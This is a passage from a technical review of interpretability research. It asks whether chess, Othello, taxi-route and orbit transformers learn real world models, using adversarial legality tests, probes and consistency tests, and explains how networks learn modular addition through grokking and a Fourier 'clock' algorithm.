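They trained 24 networks of 86 million parameters, one for each combination of six datasets and four training methods. Three datasets contained random legal games. The others came from Millionbase (a collection of high-quality games), from Stockfish playing other engines, and from Lichess. The first method was next-token prediction. The second, here called all-legal training, taught the network to spread its probability evenly over the legal options. The other two methods repeated these but added a linear board probe, trained together with the network.

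On test games, the networks trained on the three largest datasets made legal moves 99.75% to 99.98% of the time. None of them is strictly sound, because a sound network never makes an illegal move. The Lichess network with ordinary training errs on 0.15% of moves. An average Lichess game has about 70 moves, so about one game in ten would contain an error if errors were independent.

The adversary measures how easily an opponent can bring such errors about. It plays White, always legally, and chooses each move as follows:

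1. Try every legal move and compute the network's probabilities for Black's reply.
2. For each of these moves, find the illegal reply with the highest probability.
3. Play the move for which that probability is largest.
4. Stop if the network's reply is illegal, and otherwise repeat.

In symbols, it plays

$$a^* = \arg\max_{a \in W(s)} \; \max_{b \notin W(sa)} M(b \mid sa),$$

where $M(b \mid sa)$ is the probability of reply $b$ after move $a$. Each network faced this opponent from 1,000 openings of ten moves taken from its own training data.

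The adversary won at least 97% of its games against every network trained on random games, but only 38–39% against the Lichess network with ordinary training. The table gives results for a variant that adds up the probabilities of all illegal replies instead of using only the largest. The baseline is an opponent that plays random legal moves.

| Training games | Legal moves on test games | Failures against random play | Failures against the adversary | Failures against the adversary after all-legal training |
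|---|---|---|---|---|
| 500,000 random | 96.3% | 95.4% | 100.0% | 100.0% |
| 2 million random | 99.1% | 85.4% | 99.9% | 99.9% |
| 10 million random | 99.9% | 67.3% | 99.4% | 96.7% |
| 500,000 Millionbase | 96.4% | 82.3% | 100.0% | 100.0% |
| 8 million Stockfish | 99.8% | 14.9% | 64.4% | 98.5% |
| 16 million Lichess | 99.9% | 10.7% | 48.1% | 95.1% |

The first three columns are for ordinary training. More data helps, and with ordinary training the large sets of purposeful games appear to help most. But the figures are failures per game, and some networks play much longer games than others. Against random play, games with the ordinary Lichess network lasted about 50 moves after the opening and most ended without a failure, probably because a network trained on human games soon checkmates a random opponent. With all-legal training, the games lasted about 132 moves and 91% ended in failure.

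No training game had more than 150 moves, and many networks, especially those with all-legal training on large datasets, also break down abruptly past that point. Balogh and Jelasity separately counted illegal moves and false announcements that the game is over. For the all-legal Lichess network against random play, these two kinds of failure add up to about 17% of games. Breakdowns past the length limit probably account for most of the remaining failures.

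Balogh and Jelasity infer that the networks have no abstract board representation that is independent of sequence length. The breakdown is weak evidence for this, because a GPT-2 network learns a separate vector for each position in the sequence, and training never adjusted the vectors past the limit. Those vectors could disrupt the output even if the network represented the board well. When they repeated the experiment with the LLaMA architecture, which encodes position differently, the networks could make some legal moves beyond 150. But these networks were less sound overall, and the original adversary beat the ordinary Lichess version in 66% of games.

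The false endings also complicate the Lichess results. About 70% of the Lichess games stop early, usually because a player resigns, and the test counts predicting such an ending as a failure. When White played the legal move that the ordinary Lichess network rated most probable, the network falsely ended 21% of games and made an illegal move in 3%. Resignation cannot explain the same error in networks trained on random games, because all of those training games were played to the end. The adversary forced the ordinary network trained on 10 million random games into a false ending in 50% of games and an illegal move in 45%.

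The ordinary Lichess network looks much less sound when the game starts from an unfamiliar position. The original adversary's success rate rose from under 39% to 67% after 20 random opening moves, to 79% after 40, and to 86% after 60 (30 by each player). Even random play then caused a failure in half the games. Imitating weak players could explain poor moves here but not illegal ones, since weak players' training games are legal too. Balogh and Jelasity more plausibly suggest that the network's moves usually lead to familiar positions, where it makes few errors.

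Chess transformers do better in tests that are not adversarial. *Out-of-distribution Tests Reveal Compositionality in Chess Transformers* (2025) reports that they choose good moves in unusual puzzles. They also adapt their basic strategy to Chess960, a variant that shuffles the pieces' starting positions, though they play it less well than programs that use search. These findings are compatible with the adversarial results, because a network can handle most strange positions and still fail in those an opponent seeks out.

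### Whether the moves depend on the probed board

Balogh and Jelasity also conclude that the boards their probes recover have no causal role in most of the networks' predictions. This appears to contradict Karvonen, whose edits to the model's internal board changed its moves.

Part of their evidence comes from another adversary, which plays whichever legal move most increases the board probe's error. This makes the probe less accurate, but against all 12 networks trained on random games, it causes fewer failures than random play does. They also compared the last-layer gradients of the board probe's error and the next-token prediction error. The cosine similarity between them averaged at most 0.034, so the changes that would improve the probed board are nearly orthogonal to those that would improve the predicted move. Training the probe together with the network raised the probe's accuracy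 to almost 100% on the large datasets but barely affected soundness.

All these probes read the output of the last layer, where one would expect board information to have little influence. No layers remain to work out a legal move from it, and the model only has to convert the activation into scores for the next token. Later positions in the sequence cannot read this output either, because their attention uses activations from earlier layers. A move in this notation takes at least two tokens, so the last-layer output at the end of White's move can affect which piece Black picks up but not where it goes.

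Karvonen's own results show how much the layer matters. These are the success rates, to the nearest percent, for deleting a piece at a single layer of the 8-layer network:

| Layer | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Legal with the piece removed | 8% | 23% | 48% | 73% | 86% | 77% | 57% | 43% |

The figure is 41% without any edit, so editing the last layer has almost no effect. Editing the fifth layer works nearly as well as editing several layers together. The figures for the first two layers are very low, presumably because a strong edit there disrupts the rest of the computation. Similarly, in Othello, Hazineh and colleagues found that edits at the last two layers had no effect.

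The two studies therefore agree about the last layer. Balogh and Jelasity's gradients provide no evidence about the middle layers, where Karvonen's edits worked. Their probe-based adversary is also hard to interpret for networks without joint training, because moves that cause errors in the probe may not cause errors in the network. On the ordinary Lichess network, the probe was right on only 92% of the squares that held a piece or were predicted to hold one. It also used fixed white and black labels, which are harder for a linear probe to recover.

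The jointly trained networks give a stronger reason not to treat an accurate probe as evidence that a network follows the rules. When the probe-based adversary forced an illegal move from the ordinary Lichess network with a joint probe, in 98% of cases the move was also illegal on the board the probe decoded. The network may have computed that board mainly for the probe, or applied the rules wrongly to a correct board.

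The kinds of error fit the second possibility. In all the networks, two of the most common errors were trying to move a piece that had no legal move and breaking a more complex rule, such as putting a king next to the other king. A network can make either mistake even if its internal board state is correct. Neither study ran the more direct test of probing the middle layers when the network makes an illegal move, then correcting the board state there to see whether the move becomes legal.

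### Tracking the exact position

When a network makes an illegal move, it may have lost track of the board or misapplied the rules. The Chess-World-Model benchmark tests only for the first problem. After every move, the network outputs the position as 75 labels, which cover the 64 squares, whose turn it is, castling rights, possible en passant captures (a special pawn capture) and two move counters. A position counts as correct only if all 75 labels are right.

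Walker and Lyons used only human games for training. Their largest transformer, with 6 layers and about 37 million parameters, scored as follows on human games and on random legal ones:

| Test games | Positions entirely correct | Games correct throughout |
|---|---|---|
| human | 99.96% | 99.61% |
| random, cut to the lengths of human games | 97.38% | 76.62% |
| random, full length | 72.93% | 4.87% |

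When game length is held equal, the error rate is about 65 times higher on random games than on human ones. Every move in the random games also occurs somewhere in the training data, so new moves don't explain the difference. The network's score on human games is still 99.95% for positions absent from the training games, so it doesn't depend on repeated positions. The network tracks new positions well as long as they resemble those that people reach.

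Full-length random games average 328 moves, compared with 69 for the human games, and accuracy falls steeply in their later stages. Between moves 400 and 420, almost no position is entirely correct, although 96% of individual labels are correct. Some of these errors are only in the move counters. Over the full random games, all 64 squares are correct in 81% of positions.

These networks were trained to predict the correct board at every move, but their accuracy fell on random play. A network trained only on moves gets less direct feedback about the board, so its representation of the board probably also becomes less accurate after a random opening. This and errors in applying the rules could both contribute to the Lichess networks' extra illegal moves.

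### Look-ahead in Leela Chess Zero

The rules of chess determine which moves are legal but not how a strong player finds a good one, so researchers have no complete ground truth, or set of known correct answers, for strategy. Jenner, Kapur and colleagues (2024), in *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, studied Leela Chess Zero, a leading chess engine, with its external search switched off. The remaining network is a transformer with 15 layers and 109 million parameters that receives the board directly and has a separate activation for each square. They selected 22,500 puzzles that it solves and a weaker version does not, then replaced activations on one square at a time with those from a slightly altered board. The square where the player's second move would land, after the opponent's reply, had an unusually large effect. Replacing its activation at layer 10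 lowered the log odds of the correct first move by 1.88 on average, enough to reduce a probability of 50% to 13%. The largest effect among squares not involved in either of the player's moves or the alteration averaged 0.55. A probe could also predict where the second move would land with 92% accuracy, against 15% on a random network. This is good evidence that the network uses information about future moves in difficult positions, but it covers a single line of play, and Jenner and colleagues did not test whether the network compares alternatives as a search program does. A follow-up, *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* (2025), concludes that learned priors can override the look-ahead, so the network may represent a winning continuation and still play something else.

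## Taxi routes, Othello and orbits: testing whether a learned world is consistent

The chess and Othello networks almost always give a legal next move, but a model that tracks almost nothing can do the same. In chess, Balogh and Jelasity exposed failures by searching for move sequences that cause them. Another approach is to check whether a network's predictions agree after two histories that lead to the same state and differ after two that lead to different states.

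### A model that is always legal

Imagine a corridor with four positions, numbered 1 to 4 from left to right. A walker starts at 1 and steps left (L) or right (R). L is illegal at position 1 and R is illegal at position 4. A model that predicts R first and then always predicts the reverse of the last move never makes an illegal prediction, because the walker can always step back.

| Moves so far | Position | Legal next moves | Model's prediction |
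|---|---|---|---|
| R | 2 | L, R | L |
| RRL | 2 | L, R | R |
| RR | 3 | L, R | L |
| RRR | 4 | L | L |

The model scores perfectly on legality, but it gives different predictions for two histories that end at position 2 and the same prediction for histories that end at positions 2, 3 and 4.

The corridor is a deterministic finite automaton, a machine with finitely many states in which the current state determines which tokens are legal and which state each legal token leads to. Othello and a street map fit this description too. According to the Myhill-Nerode theorem, two histories lead to the same state in the smallest such machine exactly when they allow the same continuations of every length. Positions 2 and 3 have the same legal next moves, L and R, but they are different states because the continuation RR is legal from 2 and illegal from 3.

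*Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model* (Vafa, Chen and colleagues, 2024) proves that a model has recovered the whole machine if it allows exactly the legal next tokens after every valid history. But a model can come very close to this standard without tracking the state at all. In the paper's example, a version of Connect-4 with seven columns and 1,000 rows, the only illegal move is to drop a disc into a full column. A model that always gives each column a probability of 1/7 predicts a legal move in more than 99% of states.

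### Compression and distinction

Vafa and colleagues turned the theorem into two tests. In both, a model accepts a continuation if it gives every token in that continuation a probability above a threshold $\epsilon$, normally 0.01.

The compression test uses two histories that lead to the same state. The researchers sample 30 complete continuations after the first history and check whether the model also accepts them after the second. The pair fails if the model rejects even one token, and the score is the share of pairs that pass.

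The distinction test uses histories $s_1$ and $s_2$ that lead to different states. Let $D$ be the set of continuations that are legal after $s_1$ but not after $s_2$, and let $B$ contain those that first become illegal after $s_2$ at their last token. $D_m$ and $B_m$ are the corresponding sets for what the model accepts. Then

$$\text{recall} = \frac{|B \cap D_m|}{|B|}, \qquad \text{precision} = \frac{|B_m \cap D|}{|B_m|}.$$

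Recall is low if the model misses real differences between the states, and precision is low if the differences in its predictions are not real.

The corridor model fails both tests. It accepts a step to the right after RRL but rejects it after R, although both histories end at position 2. It accepts the same continuations after R as after RRR, so its recall for that pair is 0.

### Taxi routes through Manhattan

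For their main experiment, Vafa and colleagues represented Manhattan as 4,580 intersections joined by 9,846 stretches of street. Each training sequence gives a start, a destination and a list of turns, each in one of eight compass directions. The state is the current intersection and the destination.

Each of the three networks was trained on a different kind of route: shortest paths between the endpoints of real taxi rides, shortest paths after adding random delays to the streets, or random walks. The network trained on shortest paths without delays had 89 million parameters, and the other two had 1.5 billion each.

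| Training routes | Legal next step | Intersection read by linear probe | Compression | Distinction precision | Distinction recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| shortest paths | almost 100% | 91% | 0.10 | 0.35 | 0.20 |
| shortest paths with delays | almost 100% | 92% | 0.05 | 0.37 | 0.24 |
| random walks | almost 100% | 99% | 0.50 | 0.99 | 1.00 |

The first network produces the true shortest path for 97% of new pairs of start and destination, but it handles detours badly. When the researchers replaced 1% of its turns with the legal turn it ranked lowest, only 66% of its routes were valid. When they replaced 10%, only 6% were. The random-walk network still produced valid routes 51% of the time when they replaced 75% of its turns in this way, and 74% of the time when they chose the same share of replacements at random.

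The kind of route seems to matter more than the amount of data. The network trained on paths with delays was as large as the random-walk network and processed more tokens over its five passes through the data, but its scores were no better than the small network's.

Vafa and colleagues also drew the street map implied by the random-walk network's routes between 6,400 random pairs of points. Their algorithm adds each real street that a route follows. When a turn matches no street, the algorithm adds a false one, ending wherever the rest of the route can continue longest. The resulting map has streets running in impossible directions and flyovers across other streets. To check whether occasional errors could produce such a map, the researchers changed the label of one turn in some correct routes, at a rate that matched the network's error rate. The map from these routes was much closer to the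 real one.

This control covers only mislabelled turns. After such an error, the route still continues from the correct next intersection, so the false street tends to be short. If a network briefly confuses one intersection with another, its next moves may fit a different part of the city, and the algorithm may draw a long false street. A network with an accurate map could therefore produce a strange drawing if it sometimes misidentified its position.

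### How much depends on the threshold

The scores depend on what counts as accepting a token. These are the random-walk network's results at four thresholds, from a smaller sample than the main results:

| Threshold | Compression | Distinction precision | Distinction recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.16 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 0.01 | 0.46 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 0.0001 | 0.79 | 1.00 | 0.97 |
| 0.000001 | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.11 |

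Vafa and colleagues point out that no threshold makes all the scores perfect. But at a threshold of 0.0001, the network does well on both tests, which is hard to reconcile with their description of the networks as "very far from recovering the true street map". The networks trained on shortest paths do poorly on distinction at every threshold.

The distinction test poses a different problem for those networks, because it requires a model to accept any legal series of turns, including turns that no shortest path would take. A perfect predictor of shortest paths would give those turns zero probability, so it would also have low recall. The networks' low compression is harder to explain this way, because the shortest path onward depends only on the current intersection and the destination. Some of it may come from the test histories, which the researchers generated with random walks that can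 look very different from shortest paths.

### The map inside the random-walk network

Beckmann, Queloz and Freitas (2026), in *World Modeling in Transformers*, found an accurate map inside the random-walk network. They computed a direction for each intersection by averaging the residual stream over many visits and subtracting the overall average. Matching activations to these averages identifies the current intersection at least 90% of the time for 99.6% of intersections. In the two networks trained on shortest paths, this holds for only 13% and 17% of intersections, so the internal evidence for those networks is consistent with the output tests.

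Beckmann and colleagues then tested whether the random-walk network uses these directions. In 200 cases where the taxi was one move from its destination, they subtracted the direction for its current intersection and added the direction for another one, from which a different move leads to the destination. The network chose that move in 93% of cases, compared with 8% when they used random intersections and 0% without an edit. The network also represents how streets connect. When they added an intersection's direction and supplied a move, the direction for the correct next intersection grew most for 77% of the streets tested.

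The network still makes errors because the directions that represent the 4,516 intersections overlap. If the signal for the current intersection is weak, the signal for another can exceed it, and the network may predict a move that is legal only at that other intersection. The signal is weakest late in a route when the destination is still far away. Such positions make up 5.4% of positions in the map test and 0.1% in routes like the training data.

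Beckmann and colleagues confirmed part of this explanation by strengthening the signal. When they added the correct direction after every move, the share of map-test routes without an illegal move rose from 91.5% to 97.3%. Success with detours rose from 63% to 72%. The compression score rose from 0.52 to 0.69, so about two-thirds of the compression failures remained.

In all 146 pairs of a separate set, the internal directions gave the correct intersection after both histories, even though 94 of the pairs failed the compression test. The failures arise later, during the continuations. When the histories stayed the same but the destination was moved farther away, compression fell from 0.98 to 0.17. The typical continuation grew from 17 moves to 85, and with 30 continuations of that length, a single rejected token among about 2,500 is enough to fail a pair.

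Longer training probably helps too. Teoh, Tomar and colleagues (2025), in *Next-Latent Prediction Transformers Learn Compact World Models*, trained networks on the same random walks for six passes instead of one, because performance was still improving after the first. With ordinary training, compression reached 0.65, and 85% of routes were valid when random detours replaced 75% of turns. They also trained a network to predict its own next activation from the current one and the next token. This raised compression to 0.71 and the share of valid routes to 95%.

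Li, Viégas and Wattenberg (2025), in *What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn*, propose a definition that clarifies how the two kinds of evidence relate. A network uses a world model, they say, if its computation from input to output passes through a representation of the state. If the output depended on the state alone, compression would be perfect. A compression failure therefore shows that something else also affects the output, such as a detail of the history or interference between directions, but not that the network lacks a representation of the state. Determining whether it has one requires probes and interventions, but these can miss rare failures that appear only in long outputs.

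### Random and championship Othello games

Vafa and colleagues ran the same tests on the two original Othello networks, and the difference was much larger than for taxi routes:

| Training games | Compression | Distinction precision | Distinction recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 million random | 0.98 | 0.99 | 1.00 |
| about 140,000 championship | 0.00 | 0.65 | 0.27 |

With 10% of moves replaced by random legal ones, the network trained on random games completed 97% of games without an illegal move, while the network trained on championship games completed only 5%.

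The detour result adds less than it seems to. On ordinary test games, the championship network's top prediction was illegal 5.17% of the time. If these errors were independent, only about 4% of 60-move games would have none, even without detours. Vafa and colleagues report 100% valid games without detours, but that figure probably describes a single game. Always choosing the most probable move from the normal start produces the same game every time.

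Cao and colleagues take the contrast as evidence that a network that probably memorises patterns in its training sequences can still be near-perfect on both legality and board decoding. But the championship network did clearly worse than the random-game network on both measures.

The compression score of zero is stronger evidence. A good player's next move depends mainly on the board, so two openings that reach the same board should lead to similar predictions. But the random-game network was also trained on over 140 times as many games, so the Othello comparison can't separate the effect of the kind of game from the effect of the number of games, although the taxi results suggest that the kind matters.

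### Learning new tasks from a few examples

If a network has learned the true state, it should rely on that state when it learns something new. In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) tested this by giving every state a random label, 0 or 1, and training the network further on 100 labelled histories. They repeated this with 100 sets of labels and examined the network's predictions for other histories. One score measures how consistently histories with the same state get the same prediction, and the other how often histories with different states get different predictions. An uninformative model scores 0 and a perfect one scores 1.

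Their simplest task is a corridor like the one above, with five positions and an extra token for staying in place.

| Network | Corridor, same state | Corridor, different states | Othello, same state | Othello, different states |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| transformer, untrained | 0.27 | 0.74 | 0.71 | 0.84 |
| transformer, trained on next moves | 0.48 | 0.68 | 0.70 | 0.62 |
| LSTM (a recurrent network), trained on next moves | 0.78 | 0.92 | 0.56 | 0.61 |

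The trained transformer's top prediction was legal every time in the corridor and 99.9% of the time in Othello. But training on Othello games did not make it treat identical boards more consistently, and made it less likely to tell different boards apart.

However, training on next moves helped considerably with more natural questions about the board. Accuracy rose from 75% to 96% at deciding which colour has more discs, and from 86% to 97% at deciding which half of the board holds more black discs. These gains are hard to explain unless the network had learned something useful about the board.

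The random labels may also make the test too strict. They are assigned without regard to how similar two boards are, so a network that represents every square correctly but gives similar boards similar answers would get a low score for different states. The score for identical states is harder to explain this way, because it shows that the order of moves affects the answers even when the boards are the same.

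Vafa and colleagues suggest that the networks group states by their legal next moves. In Othello, the transformer's score for separating different boards was 0.46 when the boards had the same legal moves and 0.63 when they didn't. Boards with the same legal moves are probably similar in other ways too, and the comparison doesn't separate the effect of those similarities from the effect of the legal moves.

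Beckmann and colleagues found similar grouping in the taxi network, which tends to represent intersections with the same legal moves using similar directions. The network still has an accurate map. The grouping even makes an illegal move less likely when the network confuses two intersections, because a move that is legal at one is often legal at the other.

### Orbits without forces

Vafa and colleagues also trained a transformer with 109 million parameters on 10 million simulated solar systems. It predicted planets' next positions with an $R^2$ (the share of variation explained) above 0.9999. They then trained it further to output the gravitational force between a planet and its sun, which is proportional to $m_1m_2/r^2$, where $m_1$ and $m_2$ are their masses and $r$ is the distance between them.

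The network did not learn this law. When the researchers searched for a formula to fit its answers, they got a different one, such as $\cos(\cos(2.19\,m_1))$, for each of five samples of solar systems. A simple method that received the true masses, positions and velocities led to the correct law every time.

That method had an advantage, because a small planet's orbit reveals almost nothing about its mass. To reduce this problem, the researchers included two correct forces from each test system in the training data, so that only the distance varied within a system, but the network still failed.

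In *From Kepler to Newton*, Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026) trace part of the failure to how the network receives positions. Vafa and colleagues had divided each coordinate into 7,000 bins and given each bin its own token with a randomly initialized vector. After training, the best linear readout of a coordinate from these vectors had an $R^2$ of only 0.86, so the network had poor information about distances.

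A network can also predict an orbit without computing forces. Liu and colleagues trained transformers on exact coordinates, with some noise added for stability, and varied how many past positions they could use. With 100 positions, linear probes recovered the shape of the elliptical orbit with an $R^2$ of about 0.998, but the force with only about 0.9. With two positions, the $R^2$ was about 0.9 for the ellipse and 0.999 for the force. The networks with more positions made better predictions.

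These results come only from probes, without interventions to confirm them. The force is also easier to read here than in the original experiment, because every planet orbits the same sun and the force per unit of mass depends only on the planet's current position. Even so, the results suggest an alternative to Vafa and colleagues' conclusion that the orbit network relies on piecemeal heuristics. The network may have learned to continue ellipses, which predicts orbits correctly but does not directly give the forces.

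## Modular addition: the algorithm and how training produces it

The orbit networks predicted well, but it remained unclear what they computed. Addition modulo a prime is a small enough task that researchers can work out what a network computes in much more detail. To add two numbers modulo $p$, one adds them as usual and keeps the remainder after dividing by $p$, so 3 + 5 = 1 modulo 7. Each input runs from 0 to $p-1$, so the whole task is a table with $p^2$ entries. Researchers train a network on part of the table and test it on the rest.

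Each number is a separate token and, as with the squares in Othello, nothing in the input shows which ones are neighbours.

### Grokking

In *Grokking*, Power, Burda and colleagues (2022) trained two-layer transformers with about 400,000 parameters on tables of this kind. Their best-known example is division modulo 97, with half of the table as training data. The network got nearly all the training questions right within 1,000 steps. On the other half, it barely improved until about step 100,000 and became nearly perfect only close to step 1,000,000. Power and colleagues called this late improvement grokking.

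The delay between fitting the training data and generalizing to the test data depends strongly on the size of the training set. On a related task, combining permutations of five objects, models were trained on 25–30% of the table. In that range, reducing the training set by one percentage point of the table lengthened the median time to generalize by 40–50%. With much larger training sets, training and test accuracy rise almost together.

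Weight decay, which shrinks all the weights slightly at every step, was the most helpful of the training options tested. It more than halved the data needed compared with most of the others. But it isn't necessary, since the division run did not use it. In a plot of the output weights of a network trained on addition, the numbers lay around a circle, an early clue to the algorithm.

### Adding numbers as angles

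Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress Measures for Grokking via Mechanistic Interpretability*, worked out the algorithm learned by a one-layer transformer with four attention heads and 512 neurons. They used $p = 113$ and trained the network on 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs, with weight decay. The network reads $a$, $b$ and an equals sign, and gives its answer at the equals sign. It soon fitted the training pairs, but test accuracy rose to nearly 100% only after about 10,000 epochs (passes through the training data).

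The algorithm resembles adding hours on a clock face with $p$ hours. It has four steps:

1. Place each number $n$ on a circle at the angle $wn$, where $w = 2\pi k/p$. The whole number $k$ is the frequency, which is how many times the numbers from 0 to $p-1$ go around the circle. The network stores each angle as a cosine and a sine.
2. Add the two angles, using the identities

$$\cos(w(a+b)) = \cos(wa)\cos(wb) - \sin(wa)\sin(wb),$$
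$$\sin(w(a+b)) = \sin(wa)\cos(wb) + \cos(wa)\sin(wb).$$

3. Score each candidate answer $c$ by how close its angle is to the sum:

$$\cos(w(a+b-c)) = \cos(w(a+b))\cos(wc) + \sin(w(a+b))\sin(wc).$$

4. Repeat this for several frequencies, add up the scores, and choose the candidate with the highest total.

The algorithm needs no separate step to take the remainder, because going once around the circle leads back to the same point. Step 3 needs no further multiplication of computed values, because for a given $c$, $\cos(wc)$ and $\sin(wc)$ are constants that the output weights can store. Nanda and colleagues call the procedure Fourier multiplication, and later papers call it the Clock.

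For example, take $p = 7$, $a = 3$ and $b = 5$. At frequency 1, neighbouring numbers are about 51.4° apart, so 3 lies at 154.3° and 5 at 257.1°. The angles add up to 411.4°, which is the same as 51.4°, the position of 1. These are the scores for every candidate:

| Candidate $c$ | Frequency 1 | Frequencies 1 and 2 | Frequencies 1, 2 and 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.62 | 0.40 | −0.50 |
| **1** | **1.00** | **2.00** | **3.00** |
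| 2 | 0.62 | 0.40 | −0.50 |
| 3 | −0.22 | −1.12 | −0.50 |
| 4 | −0.90 | −0.28 | −0.50 |
| 5 | −0.90 | −0.28 | −0.50 |
| 6 | −0.22 | −1.12 | −0.50 |

With one frequency, the right answer scores highest, but 0 and 2 come fairly close. Adding a second frequency raises the right answer's lead from 0.38 to 1.60, because the two waves peak together only there.

This matters much more for $p = 113$, where a single frequency gives the right answer a lead of only 0.0015. An answer that is off by 8, for example, scores 0.998 at frequency 14 but −0.99 at frequency 35, so combining the two eliminates it. The network uses frequencies 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52. With equal weights, the right answer would score 5 and the highest-scoring wrong answer about 2.6.

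Step 2 requires multiplication, which weighted sums alone cannot do. Attention makes it possible by multiplying the vector from each earlier position by an attention weight. In two of the four heads, the attention weights and the vectors vary mainly at one shared frequency, so their product contains terms such as $\cos(wa)\cos(wb)$. The other two heads mostly make the stored cosines and sines larger. The ReLU neurons, which output zero for negative inputs, produce the remaining products.

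### Testing the explanation

Nanda and colleagues give four lines of evidence that the network works this way. The first is that its parts are periodic. Only six of the 56 possible frequencies are noticeably present in the number vectors, and later parts of the network make significant use of only five of them. Attention weights and neuron activations also rise and fall regularly as $a$ and $b$ change.

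The second comes from the output weights. The matrix that turns neuron activations into scores consists almost entirely of ten directions, a cosine and a sine for each of the five frequencies. Along each direction, $\cos(w(a+b))$ or $\sin(w(a+b))$ explains 93–98% of the variance in the activations. A weighted sum of the five terms $\cos(w(a+b-c))$ explains 95% of the variance in the final scores.

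The third piece of evidence comes from individual neurons. For 433 of the 512 neurons, a formula with products of cosines and sines at a single frequency explains more than 85% of the variance in activation. Replacing these neurons with their formulas raised the test loss (a measure of error on unseen pairs) by only 3% and left accuracy unchanged.

The fourth line of evidence is ablation:

| Change to the trained network | Test loss |
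|---|---|
| none | 0.00000024 |
| keep only the five key frequencies in the scores | 0.00000007 |
| keep only the ten directions in the neuron activations | 0.00000012 |
| remove those ten directions | 5.27 |
| (guessing uniformly, for comparison) | 4.73 |

Removing everything outside the key frequencies slightly improves the network, but only in its confidence, because its accuracy was already essentially perfect. Removing the ten directions makes it worse than guessing. This is stronger evidence than most of the Othello results because the proposed algorithm predicts which small part of the network is sufficient.

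Four more networks with different random starting weights used the same algorithm with three or four frequencies, though the particular frequencies varied. Networks trained with a different prime, number of layers or share of training data also learned versions of the algorithm. The fit was sometimes worse, and in one network trained on 80% of the pairs, the cosine terms explained only 64% of the variance in the scores. Networks trained with dropout, which randomly switches off neurons during training, used more frequencies, and their number vectors were not concentrated on a few of them.

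In a later review of the original write-up, *A Mechanistic Interpretability Analysis of Grokking*, Nanda says that people often overrate the work and that a small model on a clean task made interpretability unusually easy.

### What one neuron contributes

In *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition*, He, Wang and colleagues (2026) explain more exactly how neurons produce the required products, using a simpler network. It has no attention, and one layer of 512 neurons receives both numbers through the same weights. They trained it on the whole table for $p = 23$.

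After training, each neuron's weights follow a single wave. Its input from $a$ and $b$ is proportional to $\cos(wa+\phi) + \cos(wb+\phi)$, where the phase $\phi$ shifts the wave sideways. Its output weight for candidate $c$ follows $\cos(wc+2\phi)$, with exactly twice the phase. If the neuron squared its input, its contribution to the score of $c$ would be proportional to

$$\cos^2\!\left(\tfrac{w(a-b)}{2}\right)\Big[\cos(w(a+b-c)) + 2\cos(wc+2\phi) + \cos(w(a+b+c)+4\phi)\Big].$$

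The first term in the brackets is the Clock's score. The other two depend on $\phi$, so they cancel across many neurons that share a frequency and have evenly spread phases. He et al. describe the result as a majority vote of noisy neurons.

The neurons actually use ReLU, which equals $(x + |x|)/2$. The $|x|$ part treats positive and negative inputs alike, as squaring does. To test whether the network relies on this part, the researchers replaced ReLU in the trained network without retraining it. Accuracy stayed at 100% with $|x|$ or $x^2$, but fell to chance, about 4%, with $x$ or $x^3$, which have no part that treats positive and negative inputs alike.

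The factor in front of the brackets depends on $a - b$ and does not cancel, so it gives some extra score to the wrong answers $2a$ and $2b$. With all frequencies present and the phases balanced, the scores for 3 + 5 modulo 7 are proportional to 2.5 for the right answer, 0.75 for 6 and 3 (the doubles of 3 and 5), and −1 for everything else. The right answer still scores highest. The pure Clock's scores do not depend on $a - b$ in this way, and this difference is central to a rival account called the Pizza, which the next section covers.

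### Following the algorithm through training

Once Nanda and colleagues knew the final algorithm, they could look for it in earlier versions of the network. They defined two progress measures, quantities that change gradually while the mechanism forms:

- **Restricted loss** keeps only the waves in $a + b$ at the key frequencies (and a constant) in the scores. It is low if the algorithm already works without the rest of the network's output.
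- **Excluded loss** removes the key frequencies and measures the loss on the training pairs. It is low if the network can still answer those pairs from memory.

The two measures and the size of the weights divide training into three phases:

| Phase | Epochs | Restricted loss | Excluded loss | Test loss | Size of the weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| memorization | 0–1,400 | high | falls | high | – |
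| circuit formation | 1,400–9,400 | starts to fall | rises | high | falls smoothly |
| cleanup | 9,400–14,000 | keeps falling | levels off | drops suddenly | falls sharply |

During circuit formation, the training loss stays low, but the network increasingly depends on the key frequencies to keep it low. The algorithm is largely in place before test accuracy jumps, but the memorized part of the network still adds large errors to the scores on unseen pairs. Test accuracy jumps when weight decay removes that part. Restricting an intermediate network to the key frequencies improves its test accuracy, which supports this explanation.

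The measures rely on hindsight, because the key frequencies come from the finished network. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of interpretability research, describes this as the usual way to construct a progress measure. Nanda and colleagues partly avoided the problem by also computing the excluded loss for each of the 56 frequencies and taking the highest, which gave similar curves. But this still requires knowing that the network will use waves, and the measures do not predict when the jump will occur.

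### Why weight decay favours the algorithm

Memorizing more pairs requires larger weights, while the Fourier algorithm needs weights of roughly the same size however many pairs there are. With enough training data, the algorithm can therefore get the training pairs right with smaller weights than memorization needs. *Understanding AI from the Inside* credits Varma and colleagues with developing this idea into a theory that correctly predicted two new effects. One is ungrokking, in which a network that has learned to generalize stops doing so after further training on too little data. The other is semi-grokking, a delayed rise to only partial test accuracy.

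The experiments by Nanda and colleagues fit this account. The network had not generalized after 40,000 epochs when trained on 10% or 20% of the pairs, but it generalized immediately when trained on 60% or more. For $p = 53$, where 30% of the table is only about 840 pairs, it failed to generalize at the usual weight decay but succeeded with decay five times stronger.

Without weight decay or another form of regularization, Nanda and colleagues' networks did not grok, and the excluded loss never rose. This seems to conflict with the division run of Power and colleagues, which generalized without weight decay, but that run lasted far longer, up to a million steps. Nanda and colleagues also speculate that sudden instabilities in the optimizer can have an effect similar to regularization.

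Pracher, de Jong and colleagues (2026), in *A Spectral Theory of Grokking*, explain what continues to drive learning once every training answer is correct. Weight decay always pulls the outputs slightly away from their targets. In a network with one hidden layer and squared-error loss, the share of each target wave that remains unfitted is

$$\frac{2\lambda}{\Lambda + 2\lambda},$$

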